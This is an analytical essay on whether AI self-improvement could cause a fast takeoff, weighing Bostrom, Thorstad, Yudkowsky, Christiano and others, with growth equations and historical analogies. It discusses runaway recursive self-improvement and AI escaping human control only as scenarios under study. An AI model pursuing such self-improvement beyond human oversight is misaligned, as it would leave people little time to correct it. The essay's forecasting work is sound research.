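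The point about effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. Eighteen times the effort therefore produced yearly gains 3 million times as large, so recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense still fell by a factor of about 165,000. It fell roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I, and if AI's research effort kept pace with the transistor count, growth would still be singular. Thorstad's reply to Bostrom therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware. Bostrom's argument requires AI's contribution to research to keep pace with its hardware, and the history of chips doesn't show that it does.

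### Five arguments for a fast takeoff

Bostrom also describes several ways takeoff could be fast. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, examines five of them and calls them all "fundamentally circular", because each is plausible only if one already assumes that some key part of the process is fast.

Bostrom's two-subsystem argument supposes that part of an AI improves rapidly but adds nothing to the whole until it passes a threshold. Overall progress would then look slow until it suddenly sped up. The essay objects that Bostrom gives no reason to expect the hidden part to improve within hours or days. That is correct, but his argument still shows that a slow trend in overall performance is weak evidence that progress will stay slow. If the visible part improves by 10% a year and the hidden part improves tenfold a year, outsiders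 will see 10% a year until the hidden part passes its threshold. To conclude that takeoff will be fast, someone would still have to measure the hidden part.

**The narrow human range.** The gap between the least and most intelligent people may be a small part of the range of possible minds, even though it looks huge to us, so an AI might pass through it quickly. The essay answers that a short distance is no evidence of a short crossing time. One commenter thought this went too far, since any sensible measure of distance in intelligence should have some connection with how long the distance takes to cross. That seems right, so the argument is still weak evidence about pace, but it can't show that the crossing would take only days. If each new model takes six months to build, moving from below the human range to above it takes at least six months, even if a single model makes the whole jump.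 Ord proves a related result about singularities, which is that ability never reaches infinity at a finite date unless the time per step shrinks towards zero, however fast the steps grow.

An AI might have a **content overhang** if it were highly capable but had read very little, and it could then improve rapidly by absorbing a library. The essay's reply succeeds here, because what matters is the time between one version of an AI and a more capable one, and we can't infer from fast reading how fast researchers can design the next version. A commenter quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano making a similar point about training. A system may go from "really lame" to "really awesome" within days of training, but that hardly matters for takeoff, because the useful comparison is with the systems people already had. Developers also now train their models on much of the public internet before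 releasing them, so most of this overhang is already gone.

**Hardware overhang.** A promising AI might suddenly get far more computing power. The essay argues that this is unlikely because developers would already be using as much hardware as they could afford, and the enormous spending on chips since 2018 has proved it right about training. But a company that has finished training a model can use its chips to run many copies. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors describe an overhang of this kind when they estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. It requires no new chips and doesn't assume a fast takeoff, so I think it holds up best of the five. It is uncertain how much the copies could achieve if they also needed those chips for experiments.

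If a single missing insight is all we lack for human-level AI, finding it might take AI straight past human level. The essay calls this grossly implausible, given sixty years of slow but steady progress. A commenter replied that progress had often been jumpy. Christiano offers more useful evidence. He knows of few cases where one insight made something important work all at once, because a weaker version has almost always come first. He considers nuclear weapons the best counterexample, but there were strong physical reasons for that jump, including the gap in energy density between chemical and nuclear reactions and the large minimum size of a chain reaction. Nobody has identified a comparable gap in AI, so the argument could be right but has little evidence behind it.

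Most of these arguments are incomplete rather than circular. They describe how takeoff could be fast but leave out the measurement needed to show that it is likely. The essay has a similar gap when it says that science and engineering projects never take days. That is good evidence about the period before AI matches human researchers, but applying it to the period afterwards assumes that AI research will keep to the pace of human science, which is the point in dispute.

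### When a comparison counts as evidence

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in November 2008, during a long debate over AI takeoff. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson objected to dismissing such arguments as mere analogies. Every prediction keeps a few features of a case that seem relevant and leaves out the rest. Hanson called this abstraction, and thought its success depends on whether those features are the important ones.

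Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that before we group AI with human intelligence, farming and industry, we have to ask why it belongs with them. Hanson answered in the comments there that everything is new at some point, and that people can only make sense of new things with abstractions learned from older ones. His own abstractions came mostly from research on economic growth, where many economists had tested them over decades.

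Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* argues that the further apart two things are, the less one tells us about the other. If we have watched many people sleep, we can be fairly confident that the next person will sleep for about eight hours. We should be less confident about a cat, and much less confident in any conclusions about life and death.

By that rule, Yudkowsky's own comparison with Fermi's pile is weak evidence, because an AI laboratory has much less in common with a stack of uranium than with an industry that invents things. Hanson's comparison does concern invention, but Yudkowsky can still object that none of the earlier growth changed the design of the inventors' minds. If that difference is what matters, Hanson's comparison leaves out the important feature.

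The two positions are compatible. A comparison is good evidence if the shared feature causes the result in the old case and we have separate reasons to think the new case has that feature. The pen comparison meets the first condition, since instability is why the pen falls, but not the second, since we can't learn from pens whether AI research is unstable.

### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He rejects the assumption that AI's intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. Ordinary growth is too slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and even doubling every two years, it would take twenty years. A short burst of rapid growth isn't enough either.

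His warning example is world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures, and their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), written a month before that date, noted that the population was still finite, and it remains finite now that the date has passed. Population growth had long been self-accelerating, but then people started having fewer children. Thorstad cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

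He gives five reasons to doubt that AI would do better. Two are that bottlenecks and physical limits might stop the growth. A third is that growth this unusual is improbable to begin with, so we should demand strong evidence before believing in it. The other two concern what research yields.

Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, much as fish get harder to catch in a pond when the easy ones are taken first and none are put back. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s to less than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that AI researchers would face the same trouble, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

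This is a good argument against assuming that progress will be easy, but it doesn't rule out acceleration. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper pointed out that standard economic models produce hyperbolic growth even when ideas get much harder to find, if AI can replace people at most tasks and the extra output pays for more AI workers. In terms of the pond, the fish get scarcer, but every catch pays for more people to fish. A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, which is true. This route also depends on building more chips, so it doesn't show that software alone could cause acceleration.

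The remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Neither scale measures how much faster a better AI would do AI research.

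Thorstad is more convincing when he criticizes the arguments on the other side. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He argued that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. It can't show that design ability would keep rising in proportion to intelligence through many rounds of self-improvement.

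How much all this should lower our confidence depends on how probable we thought accelerating growth was to begin with. Thorstad's 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported", and an undersupported claim can still be true. Thorstad gets from weak support to a low probability by assuming from the outset that accelerating growth is improbable. Someone who finds the basic feedback loop plausible won't accept that assumption.

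*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes to critics that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but maintains that self-improvement could credibly lead, within a short time, to changes that matter for safety. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) similarly separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend.

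I think this reply succeeds, partly because Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. Chalmers had in mind a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. If AI instead became ten times as capable within a year and then stalled, Thorstad would be right that there was no singularity, but governments would still have had only a year to react.

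Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend strong growth with a mathematical model, which assumes by default that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A commenter objected that identical copies contribute less than the same number of different people, since everyone in a company staffed by clones of one engineer would have the same blind spots. One author replied that copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less talented people. Both effects are real, and the argument doesn't establish which is larger.

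### A test for any analogy

Analogies have legitimate uses. They can show that something is possible, as Fermi's pile shows that steady work can bring unsteady results. They can identify a quantity worth measuring, such as the pile's multiplication factor. They can also suggest a model for researchers to check against data. For example, economists now apply hyperbolic growth, the pattern that von Foerster saw in population, to software. None of these uses involves drawing a conclusion about AI from the analogy alone. Treating an analogy as proof, for example by arguing that AI must take off because pens fall over, is a misuse.

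A simple test exposes the misuse. Take the picture away, and ask what fact about AI selects it over its opposite.

The opposite of the pen analogy is a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to where it started when pushed. We can set both analogies aside and ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up with researchers and chips held fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the obstacle is that researchers can find each idea only once. They have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and choosing a better balance between model size and the amount of data. We therefore need to know how the growth rate changes when cumulative research goes up by 1%. If the rate rises, AI ability grows faster than exponentially. If it doesn't change, ability grows exponentially, much like the tilt of the pen. If it falls, progress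 slows down, but ability doesn't return to its starting point, so the ball analogy is misleading too.

Sceptics' analogies have to pass the same test. A sceptic might say that self-improving AI is like a fire in damp wood, which goes out because each log uses up its heat drying the next. A fire in dry wood would suggest the opposite. Even the damp fire won't necessarily go out. A kilogram of dry wood releases about 18 megajoules when it burns, and heating and boiling off a kilogram of water takes about 2.6, so wood that is half water by weight gives out roughly seven times the heat needed to dry it. Whether the fire spreads depends on how much of that heat reaches the next log, and a big enough bonfire will burn damp wood.

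The sceptic therefore needs evidence that the feedback in AI research is too weak to sustain a takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects the best candidates. AI's own work on algorithms may soon run into diminishing returns, and better algorithms may help only with more computing power. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in data. AI agents may also be good at raising benchmark scores but poor at making the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings.

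In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) identify a fact that could decide whether the wood is damp or dry, namely how well extra research labour can substitute for computing power. If it substitutes easily, an explosion driven by software alone looks possible. If it substitutes poorly, an explosion would require returns so strong that a constant number of human researchers could have set one off without AI.

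## Whether there is a threshold to cross

The takeoff argument requires a threshold, meaning a level of ability around which a small improvement in AI causes a large change in the speed of AI research. If AI ever takes over AI research, there will be a day when machines first contribute more to it than people do, but that day need not mark such a threshold. Without a threshold, AI would overtake human researchers gradually, and the first superhuman system would be only a little more useful than the one before it.

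### From chimpanzees to people

The best evidence that minds can have such a threshold is the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains scaled up by a factor of four, and that only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sharpens the argument by comparing the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human, each of which roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. If AI works the same way, several large increases in model size might bring modest gains before another brings a far larger one.

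Yudkowsky himself infers less from brain size than this suggests, because he thinks most of the difference lies in better algorithms. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, people would have evolved much sooner. The brain's growth is still evidence about the returns to extra thinking. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation let the brain do the same work with fewer cells, natural selection could have shrunk the brain. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth more than the energy it used. Brains also grew only fourfold, which counts against the view that every step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware.

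Yudkowsky lists several weaknesses in this evidence. It doesn't show how large the returns were. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, so brains may have stopped growing for reasons unrelated to thinking. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that at some point size alone stopped helping. The impressive results also all come from one species, and planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers to record the failures.

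He gives more weight to timing. In his rough dating, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern people took 1.8 million. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later step should have taken longer. A sceptic can reply that selection for intelligence may have intensified, hiding the rising difficulty. Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about

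2 ln(N) / s

generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the wait is 875 generations. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the chance is 0.06% and the wait is 87,500 generations. Had the benefit of each mutation collapsed like that, brains would have almost stopped evolving.

That is a good argument against steeply diminishing returns, but steady returns produce steady progress rather than a leap. To argue for a threshold, Yudkowsky adds that hominids never used their intelligence to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could. He expects a "bottleneck or breakthrough": a mind either is too weak to find significant improvements and gets stuck, or can find them and improves faster and faster. Minds that improve themselves slowly and steadily would fall on the border between these outcomes, which he says "need not be wide". Because no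 hominid redesigned its own brain, the fossil record can't show how wide the border is.

#### A threshold in culture

Humans reached the Moon in large part because of language, writing and the number of people, rather than any one brain. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes ideas as replicators that run on brains, and suggests that the pivotal event came when R, the average number of new people to whom each holder passes an idea, rose above 1. R is like the multiplication factor in Fermi's pile.

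Suppose three young apes watch each adult that knows a new trick, and each has a 30% chance of learning it. Each adult then passes the trick on to 0.9 others on average, so R is 0.9, and an invention reaches an average of ten animals, including the inventor, before it dies out. If the chance of learning rises to 35%, R becomes 1.05, and the number of animals that know the trick grows by an average of 5% every generation. A species could therefore become far more powerful because its members learn slightly better.

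On this account the threshold was real, but AI may not be able to cross it again because language models already learn from what people have written. Yudkowsky answers that people may be only 1% of the way past the communication threshold, since they can't copy whole skills from one head to another as machines could, and that the printing press brought large gains long after speech did. He admits that the first 1% might matter more than the other 99%, but he is "extremely skeptical" that every big threshold lies in the past. His doubt is reasonable, but the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show where the next threshold is.

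Yudkowsky's own guess about where the threshold lies covers a wide range. The low end is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, since people have run such compilers on the compilers' own code without any takeoff. The high end is an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, working faster than he did and with many lines of thought in parallel. Yudkowsky argues that if that system couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. He puts his median somewhere between the two, well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine, so even the best-known advocate of a threshold doesn't think an AI must beat people at everything to reach it.

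### The last gear

Another argument for a threshold is that the last missing ability may unlock all the others. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky's image of general intelligence as "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen in AI research. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then goes

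1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. When AI does the final 1%, people no longer limit the speed at all. The share of work that AI can do might rise by the same amount every year, yet research would seem to crawl and then bolt.

Paul Christiano, who doubts that single insights often make things work all at once, expects that by the time people leave the process, they will be improving the output only modestly and no longer slowing it down. For example, handing the last tenth of the work to a poor AI might lower the value of each result by a third but let a laboratory produce results a hundred times as fast. The laboratory would hand over that work long before AI was good at it. When AI did become good at it, the value of each result would rise by half, which would be a welcome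 gain but not an explosion.

The formula therefore overstates the jump when a poor substitute for the missing part would work. It is accurate only if the part is indispensable, like the piston of a steam engine. Even steam engines were useful while they were still weak, and they pumped water out of mines for about a century before anyone built one strong enough to pull its own weight along a track. Moving its own weight was a real threshold, but people had plenty of warning of it.

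### Worse versions come first

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) generalises from histories like this. It is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and a worse version of world-changing AI would still change the world greatly, so he expects someone to build the worse version first and profit from it. By "slow takeoff" he means that AI has large effects before the most powerful systems exist, not that AI will matter later. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

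He also proposed a test, under which takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of 19%, and doubling in one year requires 100%. A "slow" takeoff would be faster than any past growth of the world economy, but governments would have several years of unmistakable warning. Neither doubling has happened, so the test has no result yet.

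Yudkowsky objects that economic output is a poor measure of AI's power. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after they work, so AI could become extremely powerful while economic growth stays ordinary. He expects growth of around 5% a year until AI ends the world. His objection weakens the test of the threshold step, because that step concerns AI's effect on AI research, and a runaway inside one laboratory might not appear in economic statistics until it was nearly over.

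#### Why chimpanzees might mislead

Christiano concedes that the human case is the best historical argument against him. He replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a large ability that nothing had developed before. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies, by contrast, care whether their products are useful, so they should make such easy improvements as they go.

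This reply persuaded that summary's author to put little weight on the chimpanzee analogy, but it has a gap. A participant in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that if simple changes made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, simple changes might do the same for neural networks. Christiano would say that developers will find these changes early, while the rest of their systems are still weak. That holds for changes people know how to look for, but developers can miss an idea nobody has had, however much they want a more useful product.

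*Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* shifts the burden of proof to anyone who expects a smooth takeoff. They have to name a bottleneck that takes years to remove and that lets AI do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superintelligent. This is a fair demand. The obvious candidate is computing power for experiments, and people can measure whether it is scarce enough.

#### How often technology jumps

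Christiano treats nuclear weapons as a special case because physics gave reasons to expect the jump. He says he would be "pretty persuaded" if the arguments for a jump in AI were nearly as strong.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search through 37 technological trends to find out how unusual such jumps are. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by one metre a year and then rose by 150 metres at once, the jump would count as 150 years. They found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five that brought between ten and a hundred years.

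The figure of ten events in 37 trends comes from a biased sample. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers mostly looked at cases that seemed likely to contain a jump, so the result is at best a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this. It found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, assumed that a third of them would survive closer study, and arrived at 4 in 50, or 8%, which may still be too high.

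Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the assumed trend and the measure used. If the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential, British warships made eleven jumps in size between 1637 and 1876, each equal to ten to a hundred years of growth on that trend. AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fits the same ships' sizes without such jumps. The first atomic bombs released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but their explosive power per dollar was similar to that of ordinary bombs.

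A figure of a few per cent is a sensible starting point for a technology if nothing else is known about it. Yudkowsky would say that AI differs from earlier technologies such as warships because it could help design its own successors. The survey provides no evidence on this objection, since it includes no technology that does its own research.

### What the two sides agreed on in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line, and the two then argued directly. Yudkowsky granted that powerful AI would have precursors, but denied that they would come early enough, or matter enough, to serve as a warning. He said that Fermi's pile was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became self-sustaining, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. He added that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that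 had 95% of its ideas and did 10% of its business.

Christiano asked when AI would overtake human researchers at improving AI. If AI gets steadily better at this work, it must at some point do it about as fast as people do, and that is when it overtakes them. There is no obvious reason why AI would be useless when it could double its ability in a year, then overtake people only once it could do so in ten seconds.

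In the discussion that followed, one reader complained that the two were talking past each other and offered a simple equation:

da/dt = h + r·a

Here a is the quality of AI, h is the contribution of human researchers, and r·a is AI's contribution to its own improvement. Progress is linear while a is small and exponential once a is large, even though nothing in the equation changes abruptly. Christiano replied that his own models usually show the same kind of phase transition, but from exponential growth to something faster. He expected the efficiency of AI to double about once a year with people alone doing the work, every six months once AI did most of it, and at ever shorter intervals after that.

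So both men accept a change of regime but disagree about how long it takes. In the reader's equation, AI's contribution equals the human one when a = h/r, and progress is then twice as fast as people alone could make it. AI's contribution takes 2.3/r to grow from a tenth of the human one to ten times the human one. If AI working alone would double its quality in a year, that transition lasts 3.3 years; if it would double in a week, 3.3 weeks. We therefore can't infer the speed of a takeoff from the smoothness of the curve or from a change of regime. The equation also holds r constant, whereas the argument about the last gear implies that r itself could jump.

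Christiano predicted that "crappy coding assistants", then slightly better ones, would speed up programming a great deal before anything dramatic happened, and events since then have matched that prediction. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, after years of useful but limited assistants. The dispute is over what happens once AI does most of the research as well, which it does not yet do.

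### No special place on the curve

The writer Kevin Kelly objects to thresholds more generally. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argues that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, with a flat past and a vertical future. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, it would have placed the singularity in 1800. The mathematics supports this, because shifting an exponential in time only multiplies it by a constant. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* adds that exponential growth doesn't make a quantity special, since a savings account also grows exponentially.

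Kelly was criticizing the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had charted how major events have come faster and faster since life began. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) defends the chart but concedes that it shows only past acceleration and that nobody should extend the line. Kurzweil replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that the word "singularity" was never meant to suggest infinity. He compared it to a black hole's event horizon, past which an outside observer can hardly see.

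Kelly is right about exponentials, but that doesn't settle whether AI has a threshold. An intelligence explosion needs faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks, so some dates on the curve do differ from others. A smooth input can also cause an abrupt change. For example, the lift on an aeroplane's wings grows with the square of its speed, so at 90% of take-off speed the wings carry 81% of the weight and the plane is still on the runway. When a reader later made a similar argument, that phase transitions have nothing to do with the rate of change, Kelly agreed and accepted that one could come any day.

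Kelly's essay also contains a threshold. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but can't make a mind cleverer than itself. Some minds may be able to build only an equal, and others may be able to build a cleverer successor that can do the same. Kelly writes that people assume they belong to the last group, but nobody has shown it. Kelly also thinks that people living through such a transition would notice nothing unusual until it was over, so it is worth asking whether AI has already crossed the threshold.

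### Superhuman mathematics, unfinished freelance work

In 2026 AI did mathematics that no person had managed. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

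AI agents did less well on more ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of them. In results Anthropic published in November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, the highest so far, and two other leading models scored about 21%.

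Steady improvement could produce a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, even though the jump looks like a threshold. Suppose a project has twenty parts and fails if any one of them is wrong. An agent that gets each part right 83% of the time finishes about 2.4% of its projects, and one that gets each part right 96% of the time finishes about 44%. Real projects are less tidy, but pass-or-fail tests, including whether a famous theorem has been proved, make smooth progress look sudden.

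These results do refute one version of the takeoff claim, that superhuman ability in any demanding field is enough to start a runaway within weeks. If AI ability had begun doubling every week when OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, it would have grown about 6,000-fold by 5 December. Growth that large would have been obvious, and it has not happened.

These results don't refute Good, because his ultraintelligent machine beats people at every intellectual activity, and a system that fails most freelance projects doesn't. They also don't show that AI remains below the threshold. If ability had started doubling once a year on 8 September, it would have risen by only 18% by early December, too little to tell apart from ordinary progress. Fermi's pile also changed very little in the first seconds after it became self-sustaining. By Yudkowsky's 2013 reasoning, the next advance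 probably won't start a runaway, since none has so far, but the chance that some advance will do so over the coming decades is much higher.

The Navier–Stokes result is also hard to reconcile with a threshold set at a single level of ability. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they did about a century of work in total. One agent given an afternoon would presumably have failed. Whether a model is above the threshold can therefore depend on how many copies a company can afford to run. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he wrote that a system less intelligent than human computer scientists might still take off by trying many more improvements than they could.

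### Superhuman at what?

Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check a proof, so a system can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Some AI research is similar. For example, a machine can find out within hours whether a change makes a small model train faster. Other parts, such as choosing which large experiment should get a month of a company's chips, give slow and ambiguous feedback, so success at proving theorems is weak evidence that an AI would do them well.

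How much a superhuman skill speeds up AI research depends on how much of the research consists of that skill. Suppose that proving theorems takes up 5% of the effort, and writing and testing code takes up half. An AI that proves theorems instantly speeds up the whole by about 5%. An AI that only doubles the speed of writing and testing code speeds up the whole by 33%, even though that would not make it superhuman. These shares are invented, but the comparison explains how AI can solve the most famous problems in mathematics without visibly transforming AI research.

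When someone announces that AI has become superhuman, a reader should therefore ask what it is superhuman at and whether that ability helps with AI research. If it does, the reader should also ask what researchers still have to do themselves and how much time that adds to a project.

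## When improvement feeds on itself: the growth equation and the time each round takes

An AI that speeds up research sets off a runaway only if each gain speeds up the next by enough. Most attempts to say how much is enough start from one short equation:

dA/dt = k · A^r

Here A is the ability of AI and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The rate constant k sets the overall pace and is not the multiplication factor k of Fermi's pile. The returns parameter r determines how the speed depends on the level already reached. If r is 0, a better AI improves no faster than a worse one. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast, and if r is 2, it improves four times as fast.

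If an AI becomes twice as able and improves twice as fast, its percentage growth rate is the same as before. That rate is k · A^(r−1). When r is 1, the rate never changes and ability grows exponentially, like the tilt of the pen. When r is below 1, the rate falls as ability rises. When r is above 1, the rate rises with ability, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which is singular growth. Bostrom's three assumptions about recalcitrance amount to r = 2, r = 1 and r = 0 once AI does nearly all the work.

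To see why, suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1.1 a year. With r = 1, every doubling takes 7.6 months. With r = 0.8, the first takes 8.1 months and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. With r = 1.2, the first takes 7.1 months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. Because these times keep shrinking by the same proportion, their sum is finite, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 4.5 years.

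| Time elapsed | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 6.2 | 9.0 | 18 |
| 3 years | 13 | 27 | 220 |
| 4 years | 23 | 81 | 40,000 |
| 4 years 6 months | 31 | 141 | 10 billion |

These futures are hard to distinguish from early data. After a year, the fastest case is only 28% ahead of the slowest. Not knowing k in advance makes it even harder, because r = 0.8 with k = 1.41 also gives 3.5 after one year. During that year, this curve stays within about 8% of the one heading for infinity, and few measures of AI are that precise.

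The time it takes to reach infinity is very sensitive to r. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) gives an exact solution for exponents of the form (n+1)/n, which reaches infinity at time n/k. When r is 1.2, n is 5, which gives the 4.5 years. The wait is 9 years when r is 1.1 and 91 years when r is 1.01. Moravec had expected a singularity to be harder to produce and was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough.

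### What an infinity in the equation means

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes ability will become infinite. The usual view is that the equation will stop fitting before the date it gives.

Some economists reject the equation because of the infinity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a paper that makes this argument. If r is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite time in the future, and if r is below 1, it was zero at a finite time in the past. The paper rejects both results as absurd and concludes that only exponential growth is plausible. Sandberg replies that a model doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's equations for gravity also contain infinities, and physicists use them wherever they fit.

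World population is a good example. The economist Michael Kremer found that its growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size, which means an r of about 2. He explained this as a loop in which more people have more ideas, and the resulting better technology feeds more people. The curve described a very long period of accelerating growth, but population fell away from it after about 1970, more than half a century before von Foerster's date of 2026.

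### Where r comes from

The value of r depends on two opposing forces. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones put both into a model of innovation, which several recent papers apply to AI. In these papers A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to reach a given level of ability. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Jones's equation is

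dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The return to extra researchers is λ. Jones takes it to be at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The rate at which ideas get harder to find is β.

If the number of researchers stays fixed, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows. In this model, an industry can keep up steady exponential progress only by hiring more and more researchers.

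AI changes this by supplying the researchers. Once it can do all the work, research labour equals computing power C times efficiency A, because a more efficient AI runs more copies on the same chips. Substituting C · A for L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held fixed, δ · C^λ is the constant k, and

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore outpaces an exponential only if λ is greater than β.

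Suppose λ is 0.7 and efficiency doubles. The labour force doubles too, which by itself would raise the growth rate by 62%. If β is 0.5, the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas offsets most of that gain, and the growth rate ends up 15% higher (the r = 1.2 column of the table). If β is 0.9, the growth rate ends up 13% lower (the r = 0.8 column). The same AI research could therefore lead to either result, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

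Papers define r differently, so their values can't always be compared directly. Chan and colleagues use the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses 1 + λ − β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, for example, r is 1.4 on Chan and colleagues' definition and 1.2 on Ord's. Estimates of λ and β are still very uncertain.

Ord also points out that a model of efficiency describes what he calls a labour explosion, an ever larger workforce of equally clever researchers, and not really an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something like a lower limit on what could happen, because the same AI could also work on making its successors cleverer, an effect nobody has yet modelled properly.

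### What has to pass a critical value

Good's argument starts from a machine that is better than people at designing machines. In the growth equation, no level of ability is enough by itself to set off an explosion. If the strength of the loop, r, is below the critical value of 1, even a superhuman system will not set one off.

Suppose such a system makes AI research ten times as fast at every level of ability, so that k rises from 1.1 to 11, while r stays at 0.8. Ability grows about 340-fold in the first year, 14-fold in the second and between five- and sixfold in the third. These are very large gains, but the percentage growth rate falls from the first day.

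The level of ability can still matter indirectly, because AI takes over research bit by bit and the loop gets stronger as it does. Assume that human and AI labour are interchangeable, that the number of human researchers is fixed, and that AI does a share s of the work. A 1% rise in A then adds only s × 1% to total research labour, so

r = 1 + λs − β

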